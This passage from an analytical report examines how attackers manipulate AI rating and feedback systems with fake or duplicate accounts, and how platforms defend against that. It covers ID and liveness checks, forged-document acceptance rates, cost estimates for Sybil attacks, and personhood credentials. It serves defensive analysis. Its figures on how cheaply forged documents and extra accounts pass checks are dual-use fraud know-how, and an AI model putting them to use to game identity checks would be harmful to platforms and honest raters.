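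An attacker therefore needs accounts that appear to disagree with one another. In a simulation on real data, the researchers gave each of 100 fake accounts a target viewpoint and had it rate 100 existing notes to match it. The algorithm then placed these accounts across most of the range of viewpoints. Fewer than ten ratings from accounts placed this way could lift as many as 10.7% of the lower-scoring notes over the threshold.

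The ratings needed to build up these viewpoints are a bigger obstacle than the phone numbers. Nine accounts with a hundred ratings each need 900 ratings before the attack begins. A program could submit them, but they leave a long record, which X searches for accounts that act together. The simulation left out this and other defences. X has also added a countermeasure based on the research, and four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes. The result shows that a check costing a few dollars per account offers little protection when a few well-placed accounts can decide the outcome, though nine accounts might not be enough to succeed on X today.

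### Claims of payment in ratings of AI agents

Some online shops mark a review as coming from a verified buyer, and a rating system for AI could do the same. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines a registry of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks and can pay one another for services. The registry operates on three blockchains, which are public ledgers where anyone can open any number of accounts, called wallets. It stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get around this by using a new wallet. On Base, the cheapest of the three blockchains, submitting a rating cost a median of $0.0027.

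A rater can attach a file that claims a payment, usually by giving the payment's identifying code. The registry doesn't require or check this claim. The researchers looked for false ratings by tracing where each wallet got its first money and flagging wallets that shared a source. In one case on Base, a single operator funded 80 wallets that each gave a score of 100 to ten agents. All but one of the wallets then became inactive. The method can also flag honest raters, since two strangers may have received their first money from the same exchange.

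On Base, the researchers flagged 92.6% of the 770 ratings that came with a claim of payment, and the same share of ratings with no evidence of any interaction. A payment claim therefore did not help distinguish suspect ratings from others. On Ethereum, only two ratings included a payment claim. Both were flagged, but that is too few to support a conclusion.

A rater's unchecked claim to have paid the agent has no value as evidence, because a false rater can make it as easily as an honest one. A false rater can invent a payment code or copy a real one from the public ledger. To rule this out, the registry would have to confirm that the payment exists, that this rater made it to this agent before submitting the rating, and that no other rating has already used it. A screenshot of a bank statement likewise has no value as evidence if the vendor accepts it without contacting the bank.

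Confirming that a payment exists is not enough. On Base, 669 ratings included a code that led to an actual payment. In 668 of them, the money had gone into one shared account that holds payments until a job is finished, so the payment did not show which agent had done the work. Only 6.2% of raters on Base had ever made a payment of this type to anyone, and they accounted for 5.1% of the ratings.

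Even a payment that passes every test may come from the agent's owner. If the owner pays $1 from a second wallet and the platform keeps five cents, the owner gets 95 cents back, so the false rating costs only five cents. Someone giving a rival's agent a bad rating pays the full dollar. A chatbot company can check payments more easily because it collects its customers' subscriptions itself. It also keeps the money, so an outsider pays full price for each additional paid account.

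## Government ID, face matching and vendor background checks

Most large rater vendors now ask for a government ID as well as a phone number. Mercor, which recruits professionals to write and judge model answers, has applicants photograph a passport, national ID card or driving licence, then film a short selfie video while turning their head left and right. According to Mercor's *ID Verification*, a company called Persona runs the ID check, which usually finishes within moments but can take up to a working day. Mercor checks employment and education separately.

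A full check can have five steps, and vendors differ in how many they use.

| Step | What it shows if it works | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Document check | A government issued this document | Whether the applicant is its owner |
| Face match | The applicant looks like the photo in the document | Whether the document is genuine |
| Liveness check | A live face was in front of the camera | Whose face it was |
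| Search of earlier enrolments | This person has no other account with this vendor | Whether they have accounts elsewhere |
| Background check | The person named has this degree, work history or criminal record | Whether the applicant is that person |

Only the search of earlier enrolments checks whether a person has already enrolled. The other steps depend on each other. For example, a forged passport with the applicant's own photograph passes the face match, so a match is little evidence of identity if the document check is weak.

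### A photograph of a passport and its chip

Software that checks a photographed document examines details such as layout, fonts and traces of editing, but it can't use many of the features that governments add to make forgery difficult. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra, 2026), a survey of document forgery, notes that an examiner with the document in hand can test its materials, raised elements and ultraviolet inks. A phone picture loses most of these features and adds blur, distortion and compression.

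Most modern passports also contain a chip that holds the owner's name, date of birth and photograph. The government that issues the passport calculates a short code, called a hash, from each piece of data and signs the list of hashes with a secret key. An app that reads the chip recalculates the hashes and checks the signature with the government's public key. If a forger replaces the photograph, even with a realistic one made by an image model, the new photograph's hash won't match the signed one, and the forger can't produce a new signature without the secret key.

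A forger could still copy all the data, signature included, onto another chip. The copy would contain the real owner's photograph, so the face match should stop anyone else from using it. Many passports also hold a secret key that the chip uses to answer a random challenge but never reveals, so a copied chip gives the wrong answer. Das and colleagues warn that an attacker may still be able to relay messages to and from a genuine chip somewhere else.

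They also consider chips unsuitable for many remote checks, partly because reading one takes special equipment. Many phones can now read them, but many honest people have no passport, and US driving licences have no such chip. An attacker will use a photographed licence if the vendor accepts one, so the chip makes an extra account harder to create only if the vendor requires it. Even then, it does not prove that each account belongs to a different person, since someone with two nationalities can have two genuine passports.

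### What document checkers let through

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested seven commercial document checkers in its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally. *How Federal Benchmarking Exposed Real Separation in Identity Verification*, by Microblink, one of the participants, describes more than 2,000 genuine documents from 23 states and Washington, DC, and thousands of fraudulent ones, all photographed with several kinds of phone. *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*, from the trade news site Biometric Update, mentions only documents from Maryland and California. The genuine documents were American in both accounts, so the results may not carry over to raters in Kenya or India.

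DHS measured how many fraudulent documents each system accepted and how many genuine ones it refused. The limit for both error rates was 10%, according to Microblink. Five of the seven systems accepted too many fakes, and four refused too many genuine documents. One system accepted more than 10% of the fakes and refused over 97% of the genuine documents, so it was at least three times as likely to accept a fake as a real ID.

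Microblink's system did best, accepting 0.88% of fakes and refusing 3.15% of genuine documents. Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* reports that Incode's system refused only 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.79% of fakes. A vendor that picks a checker because few applicants complain about it could easily choose one that accepts many fakes.

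These rates give a rough price for an extra identity. OnlyFake, an underground site whose operator later pleaded guilty, sold fake passports and driving licences for roughly $15 each, according to Das and colleagues. An attacker who buys a new document for every attempt would spend about $109 per accepted document at Incode's rate and about $1,700 at Microblink's. Someone earning $15 an hour would recover the $109 in just over seven hours of extra work and the $1,700 in about 114 hours.

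The calculation treats each attempt as independent, which probably makes the checks look more effective than they are. A style of forgery that gets past the software once will probably do so again under another name, and the price then falls back towards $15. But the DHS fakes came from a government investigations laboratory and may have been better than anything OnlyFake sold, in which case the real price is higher.

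Researchers disagree about how much image models help forgers. Vinogradov tried several public models, including Stable Diffusion and Flux, and examined the results as a document expert would (*Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, 2026). The models copied a document's general look but not the traces of real production, such as the textures of different printing methods or the glitter of certain inks. Vinogradov suspects that OnlyFake mainly filled in ready-made templates and used AI only for details such as portraits, whereas Das and colleagues call its documents AI-generated. Vinogradov's study is one person's assessment of selected examples and gives no error rates.

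Which software made a forgery hardly matters to a vendor. The forgery has to pass in a phone photograph, not under an expert's examination, so a template with a generated portrait may be good enough. Das and colleagues tested publicly available detection models on synthetic ID cards the models hadn't seen before, and even the best model missed more than a quarter of them. In *FantasyID*, Korshunov, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) printed invented ID cards with real people's faces, photographed them with three devices, and found that leading forgery detectors struggled to pick out digitally altered versions. Commercial checkers may do better than these public ones, as Microblink's did in the DHS trial.

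### Matching a face and checking that it is live

Face matching gave much better results. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* describes a trial of 16 systems with 1,632 volunteers and three models of phone. Software from Paravision wrongly matched different people 26 times in nearly eight million comparisons. But results again varied by supplier. According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*, ten systems met all of DHS's minimum standards, while three failed to match more than half of the people using their own documents.

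Pairing strangers at random makes the test too easy, because someone using a stolen passport would look for an owner of similar age, sex and ethnicity. On the median system, false matches were about 11 times as common between demographically similar people as between random pairs. Shufti, one of the better performers, reported 50 false matches in 250,000 comparisons of similar people, or one in 5,000. A thief who chose a passport by age, sex and ethnicity alone would still nearly always fail, though one who sought out a lookalike would have a better chance.

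In a passive liveness check, software examines an ordinary selfie, while an active check requires the user to do something, such as turn their head. DHS tested twelve passive and six active systems. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that only one passive system and three active ones kept missed attacks within the limit. The companies behind three of the stronger systems have identified themselves.

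| System | Type | Attacks missed | Honest users refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identy.io | Active | 0% | 6% |
| Idemia Public Security | Active | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| Paravision | Passive | 1.7% | Under 0.5% |

A system with a result of 0% can still be fooled. If it misses one attack in a hundred, there is about a 5% chance that none of 300 test attacks will succeed.

The trial also covered only presentation attacks, in which the attacker shows a real camera something fake, such as a printed face or a mask. In an injection attack, the attacker feeds fake images into the system in place of the camera's. A system that catches every mask can therefore still accept a generated video injected this way.

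Active checks are supposed to make such a video harder to produce, because it has to respond to instructions in real time. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) tested this in 108 sessions, some genuine and some attacks using live face-swapping software. The system asked for a short random sequence of actions, such as turning the head, changing expression or covering part of the face. Some of these challenges gave little or no benefit, and according to the study, companies often choose them by intuition. Mercor and Prolific publish instructions telling applicants to turn their head from side to side. If that is the whole test, an attacker knows in advance what the false face has to do.

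Whether a system accepts an honest person depends heavily on where they take the selfie. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine commercial passive systems on 634 volunteers. Seven of the nine refused fewer than 3% of honest users on every phone when there was office lighting and staff to help. Only four did so when volunteers followed on-screen instructions by themselves, and only one did in dim light. One system refused nobody in office light but 66% of iPhone users in dim light. The suppliers had set their systems to refuse 1% of honest users, so a vendor that relies on that advertised figure may turn away far more people than it expects, particularly those who sign up at home in the evening.

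### Why uniqueness stops at one vendor

Checking whether someone has already enrolled is harder than matching a face to a document, because the software must compare each newcomer with everyone enrolled. At Paravision's rate of roughly three false matches per million comparisons, a search through the 900,000 experts Outlier claims to have would wrongly link each honest newcomer to about three strangers. The DHS goal for matching a selfie to a document, one false match per 10,000 comparisons, would result in about 90 wrong links per newcomer.

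A vendor can require a closer match, but it will then miss more people who have enrolled twice. It can also use the face search to make a shortlist, then compare names, birth dates and payout details.

Prolific, which recruits paid participants for researchers and AI developers, has its ID checks done by Onfido, a company owned by Entrust. According to Prolific's *Verifying your identity FAQ*, the details Onfido passes to Prolific are the participant's first name, surname, date of birth and the country that issued the ID. The name and birth date are enough to catch someone who signs up with a passport and later with a driving licence. To catch someone whose second document is a forgery in another name, Onfido or Prolific would have to compare faces. Prolific's *Methodological Justification Pack* mentions a search for duplicate accounts, but Prolific keeps some methods secret, so outsiders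 can't tell whether the search compares faces.

Big developers have many vendors to choose from, and each vendor can normally search only its own accounts for duplicates. Suppose a developer sends the same comparisons to Outlier, Mercor and Prolific. One person can enrol with all three, using the same genuine passport, and judge the same pair of answers three times. None of the vendors would find a duplicate, so the developer would count three people, and the rater may not have broken any rule. Each extra account requires only the time to sign up, and Mindrift's ID check usually takes no more than 20 minutes.

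Mercor, Mindrift and Handshake AI (the rater programme of a careers site for students) all use Persona, so Persona may receive the same person's face from all three, but it might not be allowed to compare them. Anthropic, another Persona customer, sets the rules for its own users' data, and its contracts let partners use that data only for verification and fraud prevention. If rater vendors have similar contracts, each vendor would have to agree to a search across all of them, and these companies compete for the same raters.

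A developer could instead require every vendor to turn each rater's name and date of birth into a code, using a secret key that all the vendors share. Matching codes would reveal a rater who works for two vendors without giving the developer any names. But a different spelling on a second document would produce a different code, and anyone with the key could test guesses about who the raters are. Sending each comparison to only one vendor is simpler. This would prevent a rater who works for three vendors from judging the same pair three times, though they could still supply three times their share of the dataset.

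### A clean record in someone else's name

In a background check, a screening company searches for records at former employers, universities and courts that match the applicant's name, date of birth and, in the United States, often Social Security number. A good result means that a person with those details earned the degree, held the job or has no conviction in the courts searched. Only the ID and face checks can connect that person to the applicant.

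US prosecutions of people who helped North Korean IT workers get remote jobs show what happens when this connection is missing. The workers wanted salaries, mostly for software jobs, and US sanctions barred companies from knowingly hiring them. In July 2025 a court sentenced Christina Chapman, of Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison for her part in one scheme. According to the US Justice Department, the workers used the stolen identities of 68 Americans, got jobs at more than 300 US companies and brought in over $17 million. Chapman kept the employers' laptops at her home so the workers would seem to be logging in from the United States.

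If the identity is stolen, a background check can give an accurate report about the wrong person. KnowBe4, a US security training company, hired a North Korean worker as a software engineer in 2024. The background check came back clean because the identity belonged to a real American. The worker also passed four video interviews, in which the company compared the face on screen with an AI-altered application photo. A face match against a passport chip would probably have failed, since the chip would have held the real owner's photo.

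It would not have stopped a scheme that three American men pleaded guilty to taking part in in November 2025. According to the Justice Department, they lent their identities to overseas IT workers and kept the employers' laptops in their homes, and two of them took drug tests in the workers' place. People like these can pass every step in the table at the start of this section, because the document, the face and the record are all their own.

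Employers paid about $1.28 million in salaries through that scheme. One of the men, a soldier at the time, received at least $51,000, and the other two received less than $5,000 each. A few thousand dollars is far more than a forged document costs but small compared with a software engineer's salary.

A background check makes it harder to use an invented identity, because no former employer can confirm the work history. This pushes attackers towards stealing or borrowing a real identity. The check also gives a vendor some evidence that a self-described cardiologist has a medical degree.

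### What vendors and developers ask for now

AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* reports a statement from Outlier that every contributor must pass identity verification before getting any work, and that it also monitors behaviour for signs of fraud. Handshake AI asks for an ID, a selfie and a database check, according to Handshake's *Identity Verification*. A separate guide, Handshake AI's *Identity Verification*, describes this as a one-time requirement. OneForma's *Identity Verification* describes a slower process in which staff review each case and applicants have up to three attempts. If each attempt were independent, a forged document would have a 36% chance of being accepted at least once in three attempts by a checker with Incode's error rate in the DHS trial, and a chance of under 3% with Microblink's.

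| Platform | What it checks | When |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier | Government ID, phone, tax details | Before any work |
| Mercor | ID and selfie video; employment and education separately | Before joining a project; ID usually again with each new offer |
| Prolific | ID and selfie video, phone, email | On joining, with face scans later |
| Handshake AI | ID, selfie, database check | Once, before the first project |
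| Mindrift | ID and selfie | Once |
| OneForma | ID and selfie, with manual review | Up to three attempts |

Prolific has some of the strictest rules about where people live. Participants generally need an ID from the country they live in, and UK residents whose ID comes from outside the UK and Ireland must also prove their immigration status with a code from a government website. Prolific invites 13% of the people on its waiting list, and 55% of those invited pass the entry checks. If an attacker's applications succeeded at the same rate, the attacker would need about fourteen for each working account.

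Prolific says that under 0.1% of fraudulent identities pass its ID check, citing Entrust's technology. The best document checker in the DHS trial accepted nearly nine times that share. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Prolific's covers the selfie as well as the document, but a vendor should be wary of a supplier's figure that is so much better than the best independent result.

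Prolific repeats the face scan at intervals and when account activity looks unusual, and it freezes the account if the owner doesn't respond in time. Mercor also repeats its ID checks. Repeated checks should catch someone who bought an account after its owner passed the first check, unless the owner is willing to come back for every check.

Product users rarely face these checks. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that the company may ask users for ID when they try to use certain capabilities, during routine integrity checks, or for other safety and legal reasons. Those users must photograph a physical document and may also have to take a live selfie. Anthropic refuses digital IDs, including mobile driving licences. A picture of a phone screen is easy to fake, but the issuing authority signs a mobile licence cryptographically, much as it signs a passport chip. Checking that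 signature would be stronger than photographing a plastic card.

In 2025 OpenAI introduced an ID check for organisations that wanted to use some of its advanced models through its programming interface. One ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days, but that still allowed about four a year. In 2026 OpenAI introduced a check for adult ChatGPT users whom its software had mistaken for minors. That check only needs to establish the user's age, so the same adult could pass it on several accounts.

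Anthropic does not list giving feedback among its reasons for requesting ID, and OpenAI designed these two checks for other purposes. A person who presses thumbs-up from three ordinary chatbot accounts may therefore never have to show ID on any of them.

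## Personhood credentials: one account per person without a name

A vendor that asks for a passport to find out whether a rater already has an account also learns the rater's name. A personhood credential could let the vendor check for an existing account without learning the name. The credential is digital data that proves its holder is a person. An issuer, the body that checks people and gives out credentials, allows each person only one.

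Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) made the best-known case for the idea in *Personhood credentials*. They came from OpenAI, Microsoft, universities and digital identity groups, and they disagreed about who should issue the credentials, so the paper doesn't recommend any particular system.

In a personhood credential system, an issuer must give each person at most one credential, and must either make credentials expire or regularly check that the original holder still has them. Holders must also be able to use services under separate pseudonyms that nobody can link, even if the services and the issuer pool their records.

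Adler and colleagues expect existing checks to weaken as AI improves. Cheap solving services already get bots past CAPTCHAs, and harder puzzles would also shut out people. ID checks collect more information than a service needs just to confirm that a user is a person, and AI tools can fake a selfie with a matching document. Adler and colleagues therefore rely on two things they say AI can't do: pass as a person offline and break modern cryptography.

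This argument is weaker when an issuer works entirely online. If the issuer accepts a photographed driving licence, someone can use a $15 forgery to get a credential that is impossible to forge. The document checkers' error rates from the previous section then apply to the issuer instead of the vendor. A credential also doesn't show who writes the ratings, since its holder could leave the work to an AI system. It only limits how many accounts that system can use.

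The paper describes four kinds of risk. Some people will find credentials hard to get, and around 850 million have no official ID to base one on. People may speak less freely if they don't trust the promise of anonymity. Issuers and large services may gain too much power. The system can also fail through attack or error. For example, a dishonest service could trick users into uploading their ID by claiming that their credential needs renewing.

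### What happens when a rater signs up

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, describes a simple version of the cryptography in *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?* (2025). The rater's phone creates a long random number, the secret s, and calculates its hash, H(s). Working back from the hash to the secret is practically impossible. Enrolment then takes four steps.

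1. The rater shows the issuer a passport. The issuer checks that this person has no credential yet and adds H(s) to a public list.
2. The rater applies to a vendor, and the phone calculates H(s, vendor's name). This code is the nullifier.
3. The phone sends the vendor the nullifier and a zero-knowledge proof that it comes from a secret whose hash is on the issuer's list. The phone doesn't send the secret or reveal which hash on the list belongs to it.
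4. The vendor checks the proof and searches its records for the nullifier. If the nullifier is new, the vendor stores it and opens the account.

If the rater applies again, the same secret and vendor name produce the same nullifier, and the vendor rejects the application. The rater can't make up a different nullifier, because the proof would fail. A new secret would fail too, because its hash isn't on the list.

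A simplified example shows how a phone can prove that it knows a secret without revealing it. Let the secret be a number x, and let the issuer publish g^x, calculated in a kind of arithmetic where nobody can practically recover x. The phone picks a random number r and sends g^r. The vendor then tosses a coin and asks for either r or r + x. It can check either answer, since g^(r + x) must equal g^r times g^x.

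Someone who knows x can always answer, but someone who doesn't can prepare for only one of the two questions, so they fail each round half the time and have about a one in a billion chance of passing 30 rounds. The vendor doesn't learn x, because it never gets both r and r + x in the same round, and either one alone is a random number.

This example still reveals which published entry belongs to the rater. Real systems use more elaborate proofs that cover the whole list, such as ring signatures, which show that some member of a group signed a message but not which one. These proofs hide the rater only among the people on the list, which is little protection if the issuer has enrolled twenty.

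If the rater joins another vendor, the phone combines the same secret with a different name and gets an unrelated nullifier. The two vendors can compare all their records without finding a match. The issuer can't help them either, because it has H(s) but not s. Nobody can reverse a nullifier by guessing, as they could a code made from a name and birth date, because the secret is long and random.

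The issuer doesn't need to keep a record of which hash belongs to whom. It can note that a passport number has been used and delete the connection to the list entry. But Adler and colleagues warn that the time of issue could reveal the connection. If the issuer logs a passport at 10:42 and a new hash appears at 10:42, anyone who sees both records can match them. The issuer could avoid this by adding hashes to the list in daily batches.

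The protection also covers only the credential, so two vendors could still match a rater by browser, email address or bank account. A vendor that needs a tax form will learn the rater's name anyway, so a personhood credential is most useful for product users, who don't need to be paid.

### Lost, stolen and cancelled credentials

The system's privacy makes a lost phone harder to deal with. If the issuer has deleted its record of which hash belongs to which passport, it doesn't know which hash to remove when the owner reports a loss. If it issues a replacement without removing the old hash, a dishonest person can report a false loss and have two working credentials. Refusing replacements would prevent this, but an honest person with a broken phone then couldn't sign up anywhere that requires the credential.

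For people who lose a credential, Adler and colleagues suggest backup codes, security questions or a separate hardware key. The issuer could also keep an encrypted record of the link between each person and their credential, though this would reduce privacy somewhat. Or credentials could expire quickly, and people who lost one would wait for the next. If credentials lasted three months, someone who lost one at a random time would wait about six weeks on average.

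Expiry can weaken the limit on accounts, though. If a replacement credential uses a new secret, it produces a new nullifier at every vendor, so one person could open four accounts a year with three-month credentials. A vendor can limit each person to one working account at a time by requiring account holders to present a valid credential every quarter and closing the accounts of those who don't. But a suspended rater could still return with the next credential, unless the issuer makes people keep the same secret when they renew.

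Theft of the secret is worse than loss because a thief who copies it can open an account at any service the owner hasn't joined, which prevents the owner from opening one there later. The thief can also calculate the owner's nullifier for every service and look for it in any leaked records. Once the issuer removes the hash from its list, new proofs will fail, but accounts the thief has already opened will keep working until a service asks for another proof.

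### Four ways to decide who gets one

The cryptography enforces one account per credential. The issuer has to limit each person to one credential, which it can do with state ID, biometrics, in-person gatherings or vouching by acquaintances. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues, 2020), a review of proof-of-personhood systems, says a good test should be easy for a person to pass once and hard for the same person to pass twice. It says systems should also protect privacy and work without a central authority, and it describes combining all three aims as a trilemma.

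In *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy*, Ford (2020) judged each approach by whether it lets nearly everyone take part, gives each person an equal vote, resists fraud and theft, and protects privacy.

| Basis for the credential | Open to nearly everyone | One person, one vote | Secure | Private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government ID | No | Doubtful | Doubtful | No |
| Biometrics | Doubtful | Yes | Doubtful | No |
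| In-person gatherings | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vouching | No | Doubtful | No | No |

Ford helped invent the approach that gets four yeses, and admits that the comparison is informal and uses Ford's own goals. A yes means only that a well-designed system could probably reach the goal. The table is more useful for the reasons behind each failure than as a ranking.

Government ID is the easiest basis for a personhood credential because governments have already checked people's identities. Software such as ZKPassport uses a phone to read a passport's chip and proves that a government signed the data, without showing the data to the service. According to IPTF, an Ethereum privacy project, ZKPassport works with passports from more than 120 countries and has been used to control access to a sale of digital tokens. This partly answers Ford's objection, since the service no longer sees the document.

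But the government may still be able to track the holder. If the software calculates the nullifier only from data on the passport, the government can calculate it too, because it has the same data. Adding a random secret prevents this, but someone then has to check that each passport goes with only one secret. A government could also print passports for people who don't exist. If it wanted to steer what AI models say about it, it could use those passports to get thousands of valid credentials, all of which would pass the vendor's checks.

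An issuer that uses biometrics faces the same problem of false matches as a vendor that searches all its raters' faces, but on a larger scale. In a database of a billion people, Ford expects about 10,000 false matches for each newcomer. India's Aadhaar system therefore combines ten fingerprints and two irises and reports a duplicate only when enough of them match. Ford points out that a fraudster could register an invented set that includes one real fingerprint. A single match would be too few to count as a duplicate, and the fraudster could later log in with that finger. The next section covers World ID, the largest personhood system in use, which relies on irises.

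Ford's preferred method, the pseudonym party, relies on the fact that nobody can be in two places at once. People gather in an enclosed space, the organisers close the doors at a fixed time, and everyone gets one digital token as they leave. Nobody has to give a name, and people may wear masks. Gatherings in different cities close their doors at the same moment so that nobody can attend two, much as Douceur wanted everyone to take a test at once. Those present can compare the number of tokens with the number of people, and witnesses from other cities turn up unannounced to catch organisers who invent attendees.

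This makes it nearly impossible for one person to get a second token, but it is a lot to ask of someone who wants to vote on chatbots. If attending takes three hours, a rater who earns $15 an hour gives up $45 in pay per token. The leaderboard attacker who needs 450 accounts would have to bring 450 people, and bring them again when the tokens expire, which would cost about $20,000 each time at the same rate. People who work shifts, live far away or can't travel would miss out, though Ford suggests varying the times and letting some people prove they were elsewhere.

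With vouching, existing members confirm that a newcomer is a real person. This can be good evidence that someone exists, but Adler and colleagues note that it is weaker evidence that they have enrolled only once. Someone could get one credential through coworkers and another through a football club without anyone in either group lying. Vouching systems have also stayed small. Proof of Humanity, one of the better known, had about 17,000 members in 2022.

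### Several issuers, several accounts

If a vendor accepts credentials from k issuers, one person can open k accounts. Each issuer's list holds a different secret for that person, so the nullifiers don't match, and unlinkability prevents the vendor from discovering that the accounts belong to the same person. Adler and colleagues accept this because, with a single issuer, anyone who distrusts it or whom it refuses has no alternative. They think people should be able to hold a few credentials but not an unlimited number.

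A small k makes little difference to large attacks. With three issuers, the attacker who needs 450 accounts has to find 150 people instead of 450, which is still far harder than buying phone codes. A small k matters much more in a small vote. In the ten-account example at the start of this report, one person with three accounts reversed the result, and a vendor that accepts three issuers would allow that. An earner could also triple their chances of getting work by enrolling with two more issuers.

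A service can accept many issuers and still limit most people to one account if few people qualify with more than one issuer. For example, it could accept fifty issuers if each covered only residents of its own country. Issuers that rely on the same document could also check each other's records for duplicates before giving out a credential, but some people choose one issuer to avoid dealing with another.

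The cap of k assumes that every issuer keeps to its own limit. If one issuer creates 10,000 credentials for people who don't exist and sells them to an attacker, the attacker can open 10,000 accounts. The vendor can't tell from the credentials which of that issuer's holders are real, so it may have to reject them all. A vendor should therefore ask how much a false credential costs from the weakest issuer it accepts, not the average one.

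### Power and coercion

An issuer can refuse people, withdraw their credentials or decide which services may use them. Adler and colleagues propose audits, published software and possibly a governing body with many members, like the one that coordinates internet domain names. They also rely on competition between issuers. Audits can uncover false credentials, but competition helps only people who can get a credential elsewhere. A vendor that accepts more issuers gives people more choice but weakens its limit on accounts per person, because an attacker may get a credential from each issuer.

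Coercion is a more serious problem for the cryptography. Buterin points out that a government or employer could force someone to hand over the secret s, then use it to calculate that person's nullifier for every service and find all their accounts, including old ones. Passwords carry less of this risk, because someone who gives up one password may still be able to hide their other accounts.

One defence is for the phone and the service to calculate the nullifier together, each using its own secret. The user then can't reveal an account without the service's cooperation. Buterin thinks this makes coercion harder but not impossible, and the service must always have a system available to do its part.

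Ford has a cleverer defence for gatherings, in which each person goes alone into a booth where a machine prints one real token and several fakes. Only that person knows which token is real, so they can give a fake to anyone who threatens or bribes them, and votes made with the fake won't count. This could work on a site like Arena if the site never shows which votes it counted. It wouldn't work for paid rating, because the person who demanded the token would soon notice that its account never received any money.

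### Buterin's case for more than one identity

Buterin's main objection is that limiting people to one account makes them easier to identify, even if nobody is coerced and the cryptography works perfectly. An ordinary person can get about five Google accounts today, and many people use separate accounts for their public and private lives. A service that allows one account per person prevents this separation. It wouldn't know the person's name, but everything they did there would be linked to one pseudonym, and a single slip could reveal who they are. About 33 bits of information are enough to single out one person in the world, and AI tools can gather them from word choice and posting times.

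The objection has less force for feedback than for social media, because nobody needs two votes on the same pair of answers to protect their privacy. It has more force for chatbot accounts, since someone may want to keep medical questions separate from work, but a company can limit each person's feedback without limiting their accounts. Ford proposes something similar for social networks, where people could hold several accounts but their likes for the same post would count only once.

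Nullifiers would let a chatbot company limit each person's ratings without knowing which accounts belong to the same person. Suppose it wants to count at most 100 ratings per person each month. The phone could number the ratings from 1 to 100 and calculate a separate nullifier for each from the secret, the company's name, the month and the number. The company would refuse any nullifier it had already received, so all of a person's accounts would share one limit. But the company could no longer study one person's ratings across accounts for signs of manipulation.

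Buterin proposes that N identities should cost N² in total. He reasons that in a vote, someone with ten times the resources can buy ten times the votes and also has ten times as much at stake in the result, so they benefit a hundred times as much from voting. The cost should grow at the same rate. The Nth identity then costs 2N − 1 times as much as the first, so a few pseudonyms remain affordable.

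If the first account cost $0.26, the average price of a US phone code, five accounts would cost $6.50 in total. The 450 accounts in the leaderboard attack would cost $52,650, compared with $117 at a flat price. But to charge more for the fifth identity, someone has to know that it is the fifth. An issuer could keep count, but Buterin doesn't want there to be a known number of identities that a government could demand to see.

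Buterin therefore hopes to get close to this result through what he calls plural identity, where people use many kinds of ID and no issuer has nearly the whole market. Governments and companies would issue some of these IDs, and others would come from networks of people who vouch for each other. Someone without a passport could use another kind of ID, and a government couldn't be sure how many IDs a person had. According to IPTF's *resilient plural identity*, Human Passport already combines several weak signals into one score to keep extra identities out of grant funding rounds.

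He argues that the current mixture of Google accounts, phone numbers and government IDs already makes each additional identity harder to get, with the difficulty rising even more steeply than it would under N². This is plausible for an honest person who uses up the forms of ID they have, but it doesn't fit the prices in the phone section, where a buyer can get the 450th code for about the same price as the first. An attacker doesn't need many kinds of ID if a service repeatedly accepts the cheapest kind. Requiring several signals raises the price, but three signals at ten cents each still cost only thirty cents.

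### What users want and what Europe is building

*Personhood Credentials* (Ide and Sharma, 2025) reports interviews with 23 people about how they would want to get and use a credential. Many were sceptical, partly because they couldn't judge the risks of something so new. Their preferences depended on what data they would have to give, whether a government or a company would issue the credential, and what they would use it for. Some thought credentials could help in games and on survey platforms by keeping places open for legitimate users. Survey work resembles paid rating, so raters may see the same benefit.

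Participants suggested repeated biometric checks, credentials that expire and government supervision of issuers. Some of these measures would make credentials harder to transfer, but repeated biometric checks also mean handling more sensitive data, which Adler and colleagues want to minimise. Interviews with 23 people can reveal such conflicts but can't show how many people would enrol. What people say about an imagined credential may also differ from what they do when asked for one at sign-up.

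The European Union's digital identity wallet could put something similar on far more phones. A 2024 regulation gives member states until the end of 2026 to offer one. The wallet is an app that holds signed data, such as a name or date of birth, and lets its owner show only what a service needs. The regulation calls for techniques that prevent linking when a service doesn't have to identify the user, but whether the wallet prevents linking depends on how it proves its data.

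With an ordinary digital signature, two services that receive the same signed data can match the signature. A wallet can avoid this by using a fresh signed copy each time, but the body that signed the copies could still recognise them if a service shared them with it. A zero-knowledge proof would hide the signature from everyone. Buterin wrote in June 2025 that the EU was taking such proofs increasingly seriously, but he did not say that every wallet would use them.

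Even perfect unlinkability wouldn't make the wallet a personhood credential. If it proves only that its owner is an adult living in the EU, the owner can give that proof ten times, and the service can't tell that all ten came from one person. To limit accounts, the wallet would have to produce a nullifier, or another pseudonym that stays the same whenever its owner returns to a service.

Neither Arena nor any of the rater platforms compared in the previous section lists a personhood credential among its requirements. Adler and colleagues do mention that the credentials could be used when collecting public opinion on how AI systems should behave, because organised groups could otherwise flood the results.

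A voting site could try optional credentials by counting votes from credential holders in full and capping the combined influence of everyone else, so that creating extra accounts without credentials would have little effect. The site would then have to check whether credential holders prefer the same models as other visitors. If the holders are mostly people who follow cryptography, the ranking could become harder to manipulate but less representative of the people who use the models.

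## Iris scanning and World ID

World ID's strictest credential requires a scan of both eyes by the Orb, a device roughly the size of a football. The project, World, gives this credential only to people it can't find among those already enrolled. Sam Altman and Alex Blania co-founded World under the name Worldcoin. A non-profit, the World Foundation, oversees the protocol, and the company Tools for Humanity does most of the development.

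### What happens at an Orb

A newcomer downloads an app and visits an Orb. World describes the enrolment in five steps.

1. The Orb photographs the person's irises and face and uses the pictures to confirm that they are human.
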